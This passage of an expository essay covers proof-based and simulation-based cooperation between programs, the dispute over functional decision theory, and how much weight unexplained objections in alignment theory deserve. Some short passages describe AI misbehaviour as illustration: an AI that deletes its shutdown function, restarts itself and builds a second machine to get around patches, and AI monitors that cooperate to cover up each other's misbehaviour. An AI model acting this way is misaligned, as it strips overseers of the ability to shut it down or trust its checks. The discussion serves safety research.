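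They think PrudentBot is probably good enough for the opponents one would actually meet, because programs like TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally. That judgement is sensible, but they have no formal definition of "naturally" and leave open the question of a useful definition of the best program.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot and PrudentBot, as defined so far, can search through infinitely many proofs, which no computer can do. Barasz and colleagues expected their theorems to still hold if the length of proofs were limited. Critch proved this for a version of FairBot that considers only proofs of at most k characters.

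His main tool is a version of Löb's theorem that limits proof length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose arithmetic proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Then p(k) is true for every k above some threshold, and the programs can find a proof within their limit. The proof fits because the argument is the same for every k except for writing out k itself, which takes very few characters. Even a million has only seven digits. Two FairBots with different limits also cooperate if both limits are high enough.

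In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) assume that a program searches by trying every possible text in alphabetical order. This is still impractically slow, because even a two-symbol alphabet gives more than 10³⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters. They expect their results to hold for real theorem provers, which search more efficiently, but they were less sure that every modal agent from 2014 has a limited version.

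Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) show in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that PrudentBot is a difficult case. Their version limits the proofs in both of its checks to k characters. To cooperate with FairBot, it has to prove within that limit that FairBot's search for a proof about DefectBot will fail. Whether such a short proof exists depends on an open problem about the length of consistency proofs. If none exists, PrudentBot defects against FairBot and even against itself. The original PrudentBot avoided the problem by moving to a stronger theory, and a much higher limit for the second check might also help. For now, PrudentBot's advantage over FairBot is secure only when the search for proofs is unlimited.

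Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in the proof assistant Lean. They determined what happens when the limited FairBot meets its mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and any proof about them into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the other program cooperates.

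They also corrected an example by Critch and colleagues, about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues had expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot, but with a high enough limit on its proof search, it defects against every opponent. If the program finds such a proof, it doesn't cooperate, which makes the "if" statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so the program finds a proof and defects. The same weakness of the logical "if" made an agent choose five dollars over ten.

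### Simulation instead of proof

A more practical way to predict an opponent is to run its code. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) solved this problem with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

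If ε is 0.01, two such programs run 99 further simulations on average before one of them cooperates outright. Each program in the chain copies that cooperation, so both always end up cooperating. Against DefectBot, the program cooperates 1% of the time and averages 0.99 points, while DefectBot averages 1.02. The program therefore isn't strictly unexploitable, although DefectBot would have earned 2 by cooperating. A smaller ε reduces the loss but lengthens the chain of simulations.

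*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* discusses a program similar to Oesterheld's. This program cooperates with a probability ε higher than its opponent does. The paper objects that it is not a best response to itself, because an opponent can defect 1% of the time and still receive full cooperation. Oesterheld's program avoids this problem, because any drop in the opponent's cooperation also lowers its own.

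Simulation satisfies the requirement from the complaint about CliqueBot, since only the opponent's behaviour affects the result. It also works on a large neural network, about which it may be impossible to prove anything useful. But the program still cooperates with CooperateBot, which Oesterheld considers relatively difficult to fix.

With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and every simulation starts 1.98 new ones on average, so the process can grow forever. Simulating one opponent at random doesn't always work either, because an opponent that defects may only be punishing the third player, and the program can't tell whom to punish. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to work out which round of an imaginary repeated game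 it is in, and simulates everyone, including itself, in the earlier rounds. This guarantees that the simulations end and allows any achievable payoffs that are strictly better for each player than being punished.

Simulation is more robust than comparing texts, but Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared random numbers it cannot produce all the same equilibria. It can still produce mutual cooperation, at least in the two-player prisoner's dilemma.

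### Programs that see only part of the code

All these designs assume that each program can read all of the other's code. Companies rarely publish the code and internal parameters of their AI systems, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that have only partial information about each other. They prove that cooperation breaks down if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. In that case, if neither player randomises over programs, the only equilibrium outcome is that both defect, as in the original game.

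In the experiments, each program received a probability distribution over eight possible opponents and cooperated if enough of the probability fell on opponents it would cooperate with. When programs required 80% and the information was about how opponents behave, cooperation appeared abruptly. If the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection, but at 48% a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. These figures assume that the open problem about proof lengths has a negative answer. If the answer is positive, there is no single threshold.

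Duclaux and colleagues don't think this cooperation is always desirable. If people have AI systems check on each other, a pair that cooperates in this sense may be covering up each other's misbehaviour.

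## Functional decision theory and the dispute over how to score a decision theory

FairBot and PrudentBot predict an opponent by reading its code. A good judge of character can sometimes predict a person without any code. Decision theorists have argued since 1969 about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice. In *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published that year, box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has since left.

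*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a theory whose followers get rich in this problem and do well in several like it. Academic decision theorists have mostly rejected it. Once a problem is specified, the two sides agree on how much money each kind of agent makes, but they disagree about whether a decision theory should be scored by that amount.

### Three ways to choose

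*Causal decision theory* (CDT) recommends the action with the best effects. Nothing the agent does now affects what is in box B. If box B is full with probability p, taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. A CDT agent therefore takes both. The predictor usually predicts this and leaves box B empty, so the agent usually gets $1,000.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) recommends the action that the agent would be happiest to learn it had taken. Learning that it took only box B would suggest that the box was full, so under EDT that choice is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus on which of these two theories is right.

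EDT has a weakness that can lose an agent money. Suppose that 1% of houses have termites, which do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and perfect predictor writes to a homeowner in only two cases: the house is sound and the owner will respond by paying her $1,000, or the house has termites and the owner won't pay. An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because paying would be proof that the house is sound. But the payment does nothing about termites. Owners who would pay lose $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for owners who would refuse.

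*Functional decision theory* (FDT) treats a choice as the output of a mathematical function that may also be computed elsewhere. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent's reasoning reaches the same result as the agent. An FDT agent considers what would be different if its function had a different output. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction would be different, so the agent uses the same figures as EDT and takes one box. In the termite problem, a different output would not remove the termites, so the agent ignores the letter.

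In symbols, with U for utility, the three theories pick the action a that maximises

- CDT: E(U | do(action = a)),
- EDT: E(U | action = a),
- FDT: E(U | do(output of the decision function = a)).

The "do" operator sets a variable by cutting the links into it in a causal diagram. FDT also treats the agent's observations as things that could have been different. An agent that sees a full box asks what its function should output on seeing a full box, taking into account that a different output might have left the box empty.

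### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares score theories by "utility achieved". No theory can do best in every problem, since a mind reader could give agents $1,000,000 just for following EDT. They therefore compare theories only on *fair* problems, in which the agent isn't mistaken about its situation and its payoff "depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand". They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor cares which boxes the agent takes and not how it decides. They had found no fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they didn't prove that none exists.

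In one of their problems, a driver finds the agent dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city for $1,000, payable on arrival. She can't enforce the deal, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent will pay. Dying would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents have nothing to gain by paying. The driver foresees this and usually leaves them behind, so they lose $990,000 on average. An FDT agent would pay, so the driver usually rescues it, and its average loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.

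In another problem, a blackmailer has a computer program that will publish an agent's secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay once it is running, so she can reliably blackmail them. An FDT agent refuses even then, provided her predictions are accurate enough. If she mistakes 0.09% of refusers for payers, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, so the FDT agent pays.

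| Average result | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Termite letter | −$10,000 | −$10,990 | −$10,000 |
| Desert | −$990,000 | −$990,000 | −$10,990 |
| Blackmail, 0.09% errors | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | −$900 |

FDT is best or tied for best in every row, but Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal definition of fairness. In a footnote, they imagine someone who punishes any agent that takes the same action as a copy of an FDT agent. The punishment depends on what the agent does, not how it decides, yet an FDT agent always loses. They think a CDT agent should face a copy of a CDT agent instead, but they have no general rule for making such substitutions.

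### Which agents to count

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the paper for a journal, which rejected it. (A later paper on the theory, *Cheating Death in Damascus* by Levinstein and Soares (2020), appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*.) Schwarz explained his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In his version of the blackmail problem, the agent can avoid ruin by paying $1 and will never be in a similar situation again. He calls refusing "insane" because, once the agent has been blackmailed, "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

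His point about scoring is stronger. Among agents already facing the blackmailer in the table, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. FDT does better only if the average includes all the refusers she left alone. Among people who receive the termite letter, those who pay also lose $1,000, because their houses are sound, and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. EDT therefore wins if we count only the letter's recipients, but loses if we count every homeowner.

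Schwarz also doubts that anyone can define fairness without taking sides. A defender of CDT can reply that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome depends partly on what is in box B, which the agent doesn't control. In 2022 Schwarz added *Newcomb's Revenge*, in which a demon rewards people who would take both boxes in the original problem, so one-boxers do worse. The definition of fairness excludes this case because the reward depends on behaviour in a different dilemma, but Schwarz sees no reason why that difference should matter.

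*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) argues that we can offset the Revenge with an equally odd problem that rewards people who would take one box in the original. In the Revenge, the CDT agent gets $1,001,000 and the FDT agent gets $1,000, while in the other problem the amounts are reversed. If both problems have equal weight, they cancel out and only the fair problems affect the score, but nobody has to give them equal weight. A better defence comes from one reader's remark that FDT adapts when one-boxing is a bad idea. If the predictor fills box B for people who take both boxes in the problem at hand, FDT recommends taking both and ties with CDT. Newcomb's problem therefore does more than reward one-boxers, because switching the reward to two-boxers would not make FDT lose.

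In one of Schwarz's cases, whether FDT does worse than CDT depends on what the comparison holds fixed. An agent knows that having children would make its life miserable, but believes that its father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against children, the agent probably wouldn't exist, so FDT recommends having them. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have worse lives here than CDT agents. But he compares two children of the same FDT father. If father and child must follow the same theory, the CDT father has no children, so there is no CDT agent to compare. Dismissing the case as unfair because the outcome depends on another person's choice would also rule out the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself, which Yudkowsky and Soares use as their opening example.

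### Does the predictor run the same function?

All the scores assume that we know what depends on the agent's function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working this out is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. It is related to the problem that made proof-based agents turn down ten dollars, because both require reasoning about outputs that the function doesn't produce.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. She isn't running any player's decision function, so FDT apparently recommends taking both boxes, although the reason for taking one never seemed to depend on how she makes her predictions. He also describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. Whether the two calculators run the same function depends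 on what the sign means in that country. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, argues that without a way to tell whether two systems run the same function, the theory gives almost no recommendations.

*Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* (2026) suggests a way round it. The agent starts with CDT's recommendation, then looks for exploitable processes in the world that match its own decision process. It acts on a match only as far as ordinary testing supports the match. By this standard the two calculators match, because a simple relabelling turns one into the other. The Scottish predictor doesn't match anything the agent decides, so the agent falls back on CDT and takes both boxes. This version of FDT is less ambitious but easier to apply, and it still faces MacAskill's best-known objection, which grants that the predictor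 runs the agent's own function.

### The Bomb

In MacAskill's *Bomb* case, the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn them to death if they take that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of this person. If the simulation took the right box, the predictor put a bomb in the left one, and otherwise she left it empty. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted "right" and therefore planted the bomb.

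Suppose the person counts burning to death as a loss of $10 million, and the simulation also saw a bomb and a note. We can then score both choices at two different times.

| Choice on seeing a bomb | Average loss, counted before the prediction | Loss, counted after seeing the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Left | $10 million × 10⁻²⁴ = $10⁻¹⁷ | $10 million |
| Right | Just under $100 | $100 |

Someone disposed to take the left box will almost certainly find it empty and pay nothing, while someone disposed to take the right box will almost certainly find a bomb in the left one and pay $100. Before the prediction, taking the left box is the better policy unless the person counts death as a loss of more than 10²⁶ dollars. Once they see the bomb, the probability of being burned by taking the left box is 1 instead of 10⁻²⁴, so the loss counts in full. FDT recommends the left box because it evaluates the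 policy before the prediction, whereas CDT and EDT recommend the right box because they evaluate the act after the bomb has been seen.

The dispute over the Bomb is about whether an agent should use what it has just seen when it compares its options. It is separate from the old argument about causes and correlations, because CDT and EDT agree about the Bomb even though they disagree about Newcomb's problem.

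MacAskill's requirement, which he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, is that an agent who knows exactly what each action will bring must choose the best one. More generally, the critics want to judge an act by what the agent knows when it acts, while the defenders want to judge a policy by its expected results before the agent learns anything. Each side had relied on its requirement without putting it on a shared list. "Utility achieved" doesn't specify when to start counting, though it sounds neutral, and MacAskill found several incompatible readings of it in the 2017 paper. Abram Demski then gave a precise reading in his comments on MacAskill's draft, which is that the best theory has the highest expected utility according to the probabilities that define the problem.

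MacAskill found it striking that the paper doesn't mention this criterion, and he offered a counterexample. Suppose you once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but have since found that you prefer hummus. Your earlier beliefs favor avocado, but you should obviously have the hummus. Demski pointed out that this objection is mistaken. Say there was a 70% chance that you would prefer avocado, and that the sandwich you prefer is worth 10 and the other 5. The policy "always avocado" scores 8.5 in advance, and "whichever I turn out to prefer" scores 10. Judging policies in advance normally leads to the same choices as using new information. The choices differ when somebody else's prediction of your response affects what you get to see.

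### Replies to the Bomb

Demski compares the complaint about the Bomb to that of a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and concludes that the bet was foolish. The comparison works as a defence of the policy, but it misses what troubles the critics. The person in front of the boxes can still avoid the bomb by taking the right-hand one, while the gambler has already lost his money.

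*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) suggests that critics overlook the link between the agent and the predictor. MacAskill can't have overlooked it, since he describes it when he explains why FDT picks the left box.

*Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* uses a ransomware story to make the left box easier to understand. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100. He ends up worse off if the company refuses, so he attacks only companies he expects to pay. A company that never pays is almost always safe, but if he misjudges it, it loses its data because of the same policy that protected it before. Game theorists have long argued about whether to carry out a commitment once doing so is no longer beneficial, and the article concludes that the word "rational" doesn't settle who is right.

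Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, conceded more. He first noted that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If it sees no bomb, a real person who sees one can infer that the predictor made a mistake, and even Dai's theory recommends the right-hand box. If the simulation does see a bomb, the person can't tell whether they are the simulation. A selfish person might then take the right-hand box, reasoning that a simulation has nothing to lose, whereas a real person who takes the left-hand box will burn. Dai's theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". He thought this was a problem for a theory of human choice, but not for an AI, which doesn't need such values.

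Another reader answered that even a selfish person would have wanted to commit to the left box before opening their eyes. Dai replied that such a person could say they hadn't done so.

### Decisions and commitments

The two sides agree that someone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. Schwarz calls this uncontroversial, but adds that the commitment would turn the person's future self into an automaton that carries out a plan and no longer makes a decision.

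A recent proposal uses this agreement to reinterpret FDT as a theory of commitment. The agent makes one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Decision theory still describes which act is rational at each moment, and the theory of commitment describes when to override it. In the Bomb case, the person sticks to an earlier plan by taking the left box and burns to death, but defenders of the proposal need not call that choice rational.

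This removes much of the verbal dispute, but it doesn't recover everything FDT recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a CDT agent would change itself to do better in future Newcomb-like problems but would keep using CDT in any that had already begun. If the predictor simulated someone before they made the general commitment, making it now can't cause the predictor to leave the box empty, yet FDT still recommends the left box. To match FDT, the commitment would have to cover predictions made before it existed, and the usual reasons for binding oneself don't support that. People may also be unable to bind themselves at all. One reader of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* pointed out that someone who resolves today to wash the dishes tomorrow still has to decide tomorrow whether to wash them.

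### What would settle the dispute

An agreed definition of fairness would fill the gap in the original criterion. Demski suggests using single-player games drawn as trees of chance events and choices, because such trees can't represent unfair problems. In this setting, FDT picks the strategy that is best from the start of the game. CDT's recommendation corresponds to a stricter standard from game theory, which requires each choice to also be best from the point where the player makes it. Both standards are clear, so fairness isn't enough to choose between them. The Bomb problem seems fair by the 2017 definition, since the predictor responds only to which box the person would take. Both sides could accept that it is fair and still disagree about who wins.

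Settling the dispute would take an independent argument for one of the two standards. The best argument from FDT's defenders is that a good theory should recommend its own use. A CDT agent that expects to meet predictors would pay to switch to another theory, and an FDT agent wouldn't. Some causal decision theorists accept this result and deny that it is a fault. The critics appeal mainly to cases. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) works through a series of realistic problems meant to carry readers' intuitions about causes over to Newcomb's problem. But intuitions are unreliable evidence here. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many people would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem after reaching the city, but would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if they could see that both were full, although the two problems have the same structure.

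The remaining possibility is to treat which act is right and which disposition is best as separate questions. Bentham's Bulldog argues that decision theory is about which choices are sensible, not which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI. MacAskill would use CDT for both questions. CDT can imply that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act and that someone who cooperates is the right kind of person to be. Demski resists the separation because he thinks the best policy should consist of the best actions.

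Unless someone finds a better argument for that last claim, treating the questions separately fits the evidence best. On that view, the scores in the table don't show that it is rational to take the left box, and the Bomb doesn't show that an engineer who builds an agent before the prediction should make it take the right one. But the engineer has more than three designs to choose from. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others and has a vengeful streak, so that it would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer. MacAskill expects the best design to depend on the problems the agent will face and how much it can compute, and to be far messier than any of the three theories.

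## How much weight an unexplained objection deserves

Benson-Tilsen called the chicken rule unsatisfactory in 2014, five years before Demski published Troll Bridge. In the meantime, anyone who trusted the theorem had to decide how much weight to give a capable researcher's dislike of a rule that had not yet harmed an agent. An objection like "It meets the list, but it's wrong" may point to a real flaw that nobody has found yet, or it may be a matter of taste.

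### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term *tacit knowledge* for what people know but can't put into words. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes an example from a neonatal intensive care unit, where nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers then asked them about particular babies and listed the signs they had noticed. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the list, which became the basis of a training course. A doctor who ignored the nurses because they couldn't give reasons would have made a mistake.

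Philosophers have a method that gives such judgements a definite role. Nelson Goodman described it for logic, where we give up a rule if it permits an inference we can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we want to keep. John Rawls applied the idea to justice and named it *reflective equilibrium*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as working back and forth between judgements about cases and the principles we think govern them. According to a course handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), you start with your initial judgements, filter out the unreliable ones, and propose principles that account for the rest. If a judgement and a principle conflict, you revise one of them.

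On this view, someone who says "it meets the list, but it's wrong" is reporting a conflict without settling whether to change the list or drop the objection. The list had to change when a rule that copies voter 1 satisfied Arrow's other conditions. But in the case of Zelig, who turned out to be a "dictator" on his committee, the objection to majority voting had to be dropped.

The filter is supposed to remove judgements that rest on bad information, faulty deductions or personal interest. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* calls it rather undemanding, because it often leaves judgements that contradict each other. Reflective equilibrium doesn't fix how much a judgement should count. When a judgement conflicts with a principle, people revise whichever seems less likely to be correct after due consideration, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Rawls then wanted them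 to examine rival theories and the arguments for each. Two groups that start from different judgements can do all of this and still disagree, as the defenders and critics of functional decision theory do.

### Requirements that move

Someone who proposes a solution can aim only at stated requirements. If critics may add a requirement each time the existing ones are met, no proposal can succeed, and we learn nothing about a proposal from its rejection. Holtman suspected something like this when he accused his critics of wanting proofs that leave no risk.

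An unexplained objection deserves more weight when the critic rarely objects to sound proposals. Suppose half of all proposals have a serious flaw, and two critics each object to 90% of the flawed ones. The first also objects to 10% of the sound proposals, so her objection raises the chance of a flaw from 50% to 90%. The second objects to 80% of the sound ones, so his objection raises it only to 53%.

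A critic's record of being right can mislead too. If 95% of the proposals in a field are flawed, someone who rejects everything unread will be right 95% of the time. Alignment theory may well be such a field, so many correct rejections are weak evidence of good judgement. The record would be stronger evidence if the critic had also accepted some proposals that later held up.

Unexplained objections also favour insiders, because people give a feeling more weight when somebody important has it. Leopold Kronecker, a powerful Berlin mathematician, insisted that anyone claiming a mathematical object exists must construct it from whole numbers. Weyl (1944) recalls in *David Hilbert and His Mathematical Work* that the young Hilbert thought Kronecker was using his authority to suppress work that didn't conform. People could still argue with Kronecker's principle because he had stated it, whereas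 an outsider who hears only that a proof "feels wrong" has no argument to answer.

Still, adding a requirement late can be fair. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were late to require a standard model, but they applied the requirement to their own group's work, and it was precise enough for the next construction to meet.

### Regular environments and good feedback

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, and Gary Klein studied its successes, for example among fire commanders. They expected to disagree when they wrote their article together, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain reliable cues, even if the expert can't name them, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus since the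 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

Nurses on a ward meet both conditions. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any public information that could predict its future price. Long-term political forecasters fail it too. In Philip Tetlock's study, highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the expert is right. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and was convinced that he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as convinced about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein also think it is normal for experts to be skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. Auditors, for instance, may be good with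 accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud.

In alignment theory, researchers can learn to sense that a formal definition has a loophole, because counterexamples do turn up and anyone can check them. Kahneman and Klein cite a list of professions with real expertise that includes mathematicians. But even experts need practice with the right kind of problem. The dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists in Critch's account all guessed wrong about what two FairBots would do.

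Predicting whether a safeguard would hold against a machine far more capable than its makers is a different skill. Experiments on language models, such as Schlatter's shutdown tests, now provide some feedback. But researchers have few past cases to learn from, and the machines change from one case to the next.

Researchers may also find out that they wrongly accepted a design when somebody breaks it, but they usually don't find out that they wrongly rejected one, because nobody goes on to build it. College admissions officers and personnel selectors have the same problem with the people they turn away, and both are on the list of professions in which experienced people perform poorly.

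Decision theory is in an even worse position, because someone who thinks it irrational to take the left-hand box in the Bomb case will never discover that they were wrong. Both sides already agree on what happens to the person who takes it. The only feedback is whether other philosophers agree, and those who learned the subject from the same examples tend to. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who felt patients' tongues to predict which of them would get typhoid. He didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients and made his predictions come true. Philosophers do something similar when they teach students their favourite verdicts and then cite the students' agreement as evidence.

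### The charge that a solution is a hack

Many objections in alignment theory amount to calling a solution a hack. Arbital's *Ad-hoc hack (alignment theory)* uses the word for a patch on something that should have a simple structure, such as a utility function with a special case for Tuesdays. The article warns that such patches are unusually likely to break something else, so nobody should build an advanced agent that way. It also defends them as research, because a hack that works proves that certain properties can coexist, as parametric polymorphism did for tiling agents.

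Arbital's *Patch resistance* explains why the breakages might keep coming. Each patch blocks one action, and the next-best action is usually very similar. For example, an AI deletes its own shutdown function, so its programmers subtract a million points if it does that. The AI then writes a function that restarts it after each shutdown. When they subtract a million points for running after a shutdown, it builds a second machine to continue its work while it is off. Other patches fail because human values are complicated. An AI that is supposed to make people smile proposes metal pins in their lips, and a version that aims at pleasure proposes heroin.

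Those stories are imaginary, but the article also includes a real one. When AI programs still reasoned in ordinary logic, researchers wanted three rules: an alarm means a burglar, an earthquake sets off the alarm, and an alarm during an earthquake doesn't mean a burglar. The rules contradict each other as soon as there is an earthquake. Researchers devised increasingly complicated logics to handle this, and the special cases multiplied.

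A probability model needs no special cases here. Suppose that on any night there is a 1% chance of a burglary and, independently, a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and either one always sets off the alarm. When the alarm rings, the chance of a burglary is 0.01/0.01099, or about 91%. If we learn that there was an earthquake, that chance drops back to 1%. People who disliked the special cases were right, and the probability model showed what had been missing.

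It is hard to say what makes something a hack. The historian Gerald Holton thought that scientists' verdicts on ad hoc hypotheses depended a lot on taste and feeling. Many philosophers call a hypothesis ad hoc if its only support is the evidence it was invented to explain. Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, argues that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient. Astronomers proposed an unseen planet purely to explain why Uranus strayed from its predicted path, and there is no sign that anyone called the proposal ad hoc, even before observers found Neptune in 1846.

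Physicists had long complained that the Higgs mechanism, which explains why particles have mass, was contrived, or ad hoc. In *Philosophical perspectives on ad hoc hypotheses and the higgs mechanism*, Friederich, Harlander and Karaca found that physicists had never clearly defined this complaint, but that it rested on well-founded principles of their practice. They concluded that the mechanism stopped being ad hoc when the Higgs particle was discovered. Schindler disagrees, because the discovery removed none of the features that physicists had complained about.

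In his own account, a hypothesis introduced to save a theory is ad hoc if neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it rather than something else. For example, Ptolemaic astronomers had to explain why Venus never appears more than 47° from the Sun. They had Venus move on a small circle and simply decreed that the circle's centre always lies on the line between the Earth and the Sun. In Copernicus's system, Venus can't appear any further from the Sun because its orbit is inside the Earth's.

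We can apply the same standard to designs by asking why a design has one clause rather than another. The correction f in utility indifference passes, because N(a) − S(a) is the only amount that makes a press neither better nor worse for the agent. The repair that gives the no-press case a weight of 0.75 fails, because there is no reason to choose 0.75 over 0.6. *The magic of ad hoc solutions* gives a related standard, calling a solution ad hoc if no explanation backs it or if it doesn't diagnose the problem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made much the same complaint about their "technical" solutions.

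But an ad hoc hypothesis can be true. Copernicus had to assume that the stars were much further away than anyone thought, because otherwise they would appear to shift as the Earth moved. This was ad hoc by Schindler's definition, but it was correct. Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete amounts was also ad hoc and correct, though he disliked it himself and physicists spent decades trying to justify it. The objection that a design is ad hoc is a good reason to keep looking for an explanation, but it is evidence that the design will fail only to the extent that Arbital is right that special cases tend to break things.

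### Hilbert and the missing list

In the nineteenth century many mathematicians studied *invariants*, quantities that keep their value when the variables change in certain ways. If we replace x by x + y in ax² + bxy + cy², the coefficients become a, 2a + b and a + b + c, but b² − 4ac stays the same. The main problem was to find, for any type of expression, a finite list of invariants from which all the others could be built. In 1868 Paul Gordan solved it for expressions in two variables, with a method that produces the list. That began what MacTutor, a history of mathematics website, calls "a twenty-year search" for a more general proof. In 1888 Hilbert proved that a finite list always exists, but he didn't say how to find it.

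His main tool, now called the basis theorem, is that any collection of polynomials contains a finite number that generate all the rest. A simple case shows why this may not help anyone find them. Suppose a machine prints powers of x one at a time, starting with x⁹, x⁷, x⁷. The lowest power it ever prints generates the others, just as x⁷ × x² gives x⁹. A lowest power must exist because the exponents can't keep falling forever. But however long we watch, the machine might still print a lower power later, such as x³, so we can't be sure we've seen the lowest.

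According to a famous story, which Weyl repeats, Gordan cried out, "This is not mathematics, it is theology!" The philosopher Colin McLarty thinks Gordan probably did say it, but doubts that he was trying to block the new mathematics. *Algebra 1 versus Algebra 2* (Corfield, 2007) reports McLarty's findings. The earliest source McLarty found is an obituary from 1914, about 25 years after the event, and one contemporary took the remark as a compliment. Hilbert credited Gordan's "stimulating help". Gordan did think Hilbert's paper wasn't ready for publication, but he wanted a clearer argument and a fuller development of the idea. He later simplified the proof himself and reportedly said that even theology has its uses.

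Whatever Gordan meant, *About Gordan's algorithm for binary forms* (2014) notes that other people criticised the proof for not being constructive. If they meant that Hilbert hadn't really proved his theorem, they lost that argument, because the theorem stands and modern algebra relies on it. But they weren't adding a new requirement by asking for a list, since the problem had always been to *find* one.

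Hilbert met that demand within a few years by proving an upper limit on the complexity of the invariants needed to start building the list. For an expression of degree n in three variables, their "weight", a rough measure of complexity, is at most 9n(3n + 1)⁸. When n is 3, the limit is 2.7 billion, so the search is finite but far too long to do by hand.

The complaint survived as an explicit requirement, *constructivity*, which mathematicians can choose to impose. L. E. J. Brouwer made it the basis of his mathematics. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), he held that the nature of mathematical objects depends on the constructions that bring them into existence. Logicians can now measure how far a theorem falls short of constructivity by working out which axioms its proof needs. *A Reverse Mathematical Analysis of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz and Basis Theorem* (Kulshreshtha,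 2024) reviews results of this kind. A weak system called RCA₀ is enough to prove some versions of the Nullstellensatz, the theorem Hilbert used to meet Gordan's demand, but not the basis theorem, which needs a stronger form of induction. This ranking can depend on how the theorems are formulated. Constructivity is worth requiring when someone needs the list itself, but not when they only want to know whether a finite list exists.

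### Does a flaw turn up?

One way to test an unexplained objection is to see whether anyone later finds a case in which the proposal does something even its supporters don't want. The table applies this test to some of the objections described so far.

| Objection | Flaw that turned up |
|---|---|
| The 0.75 weighting is a hack | The agent plans as if it had prevented most asteroid impacts |
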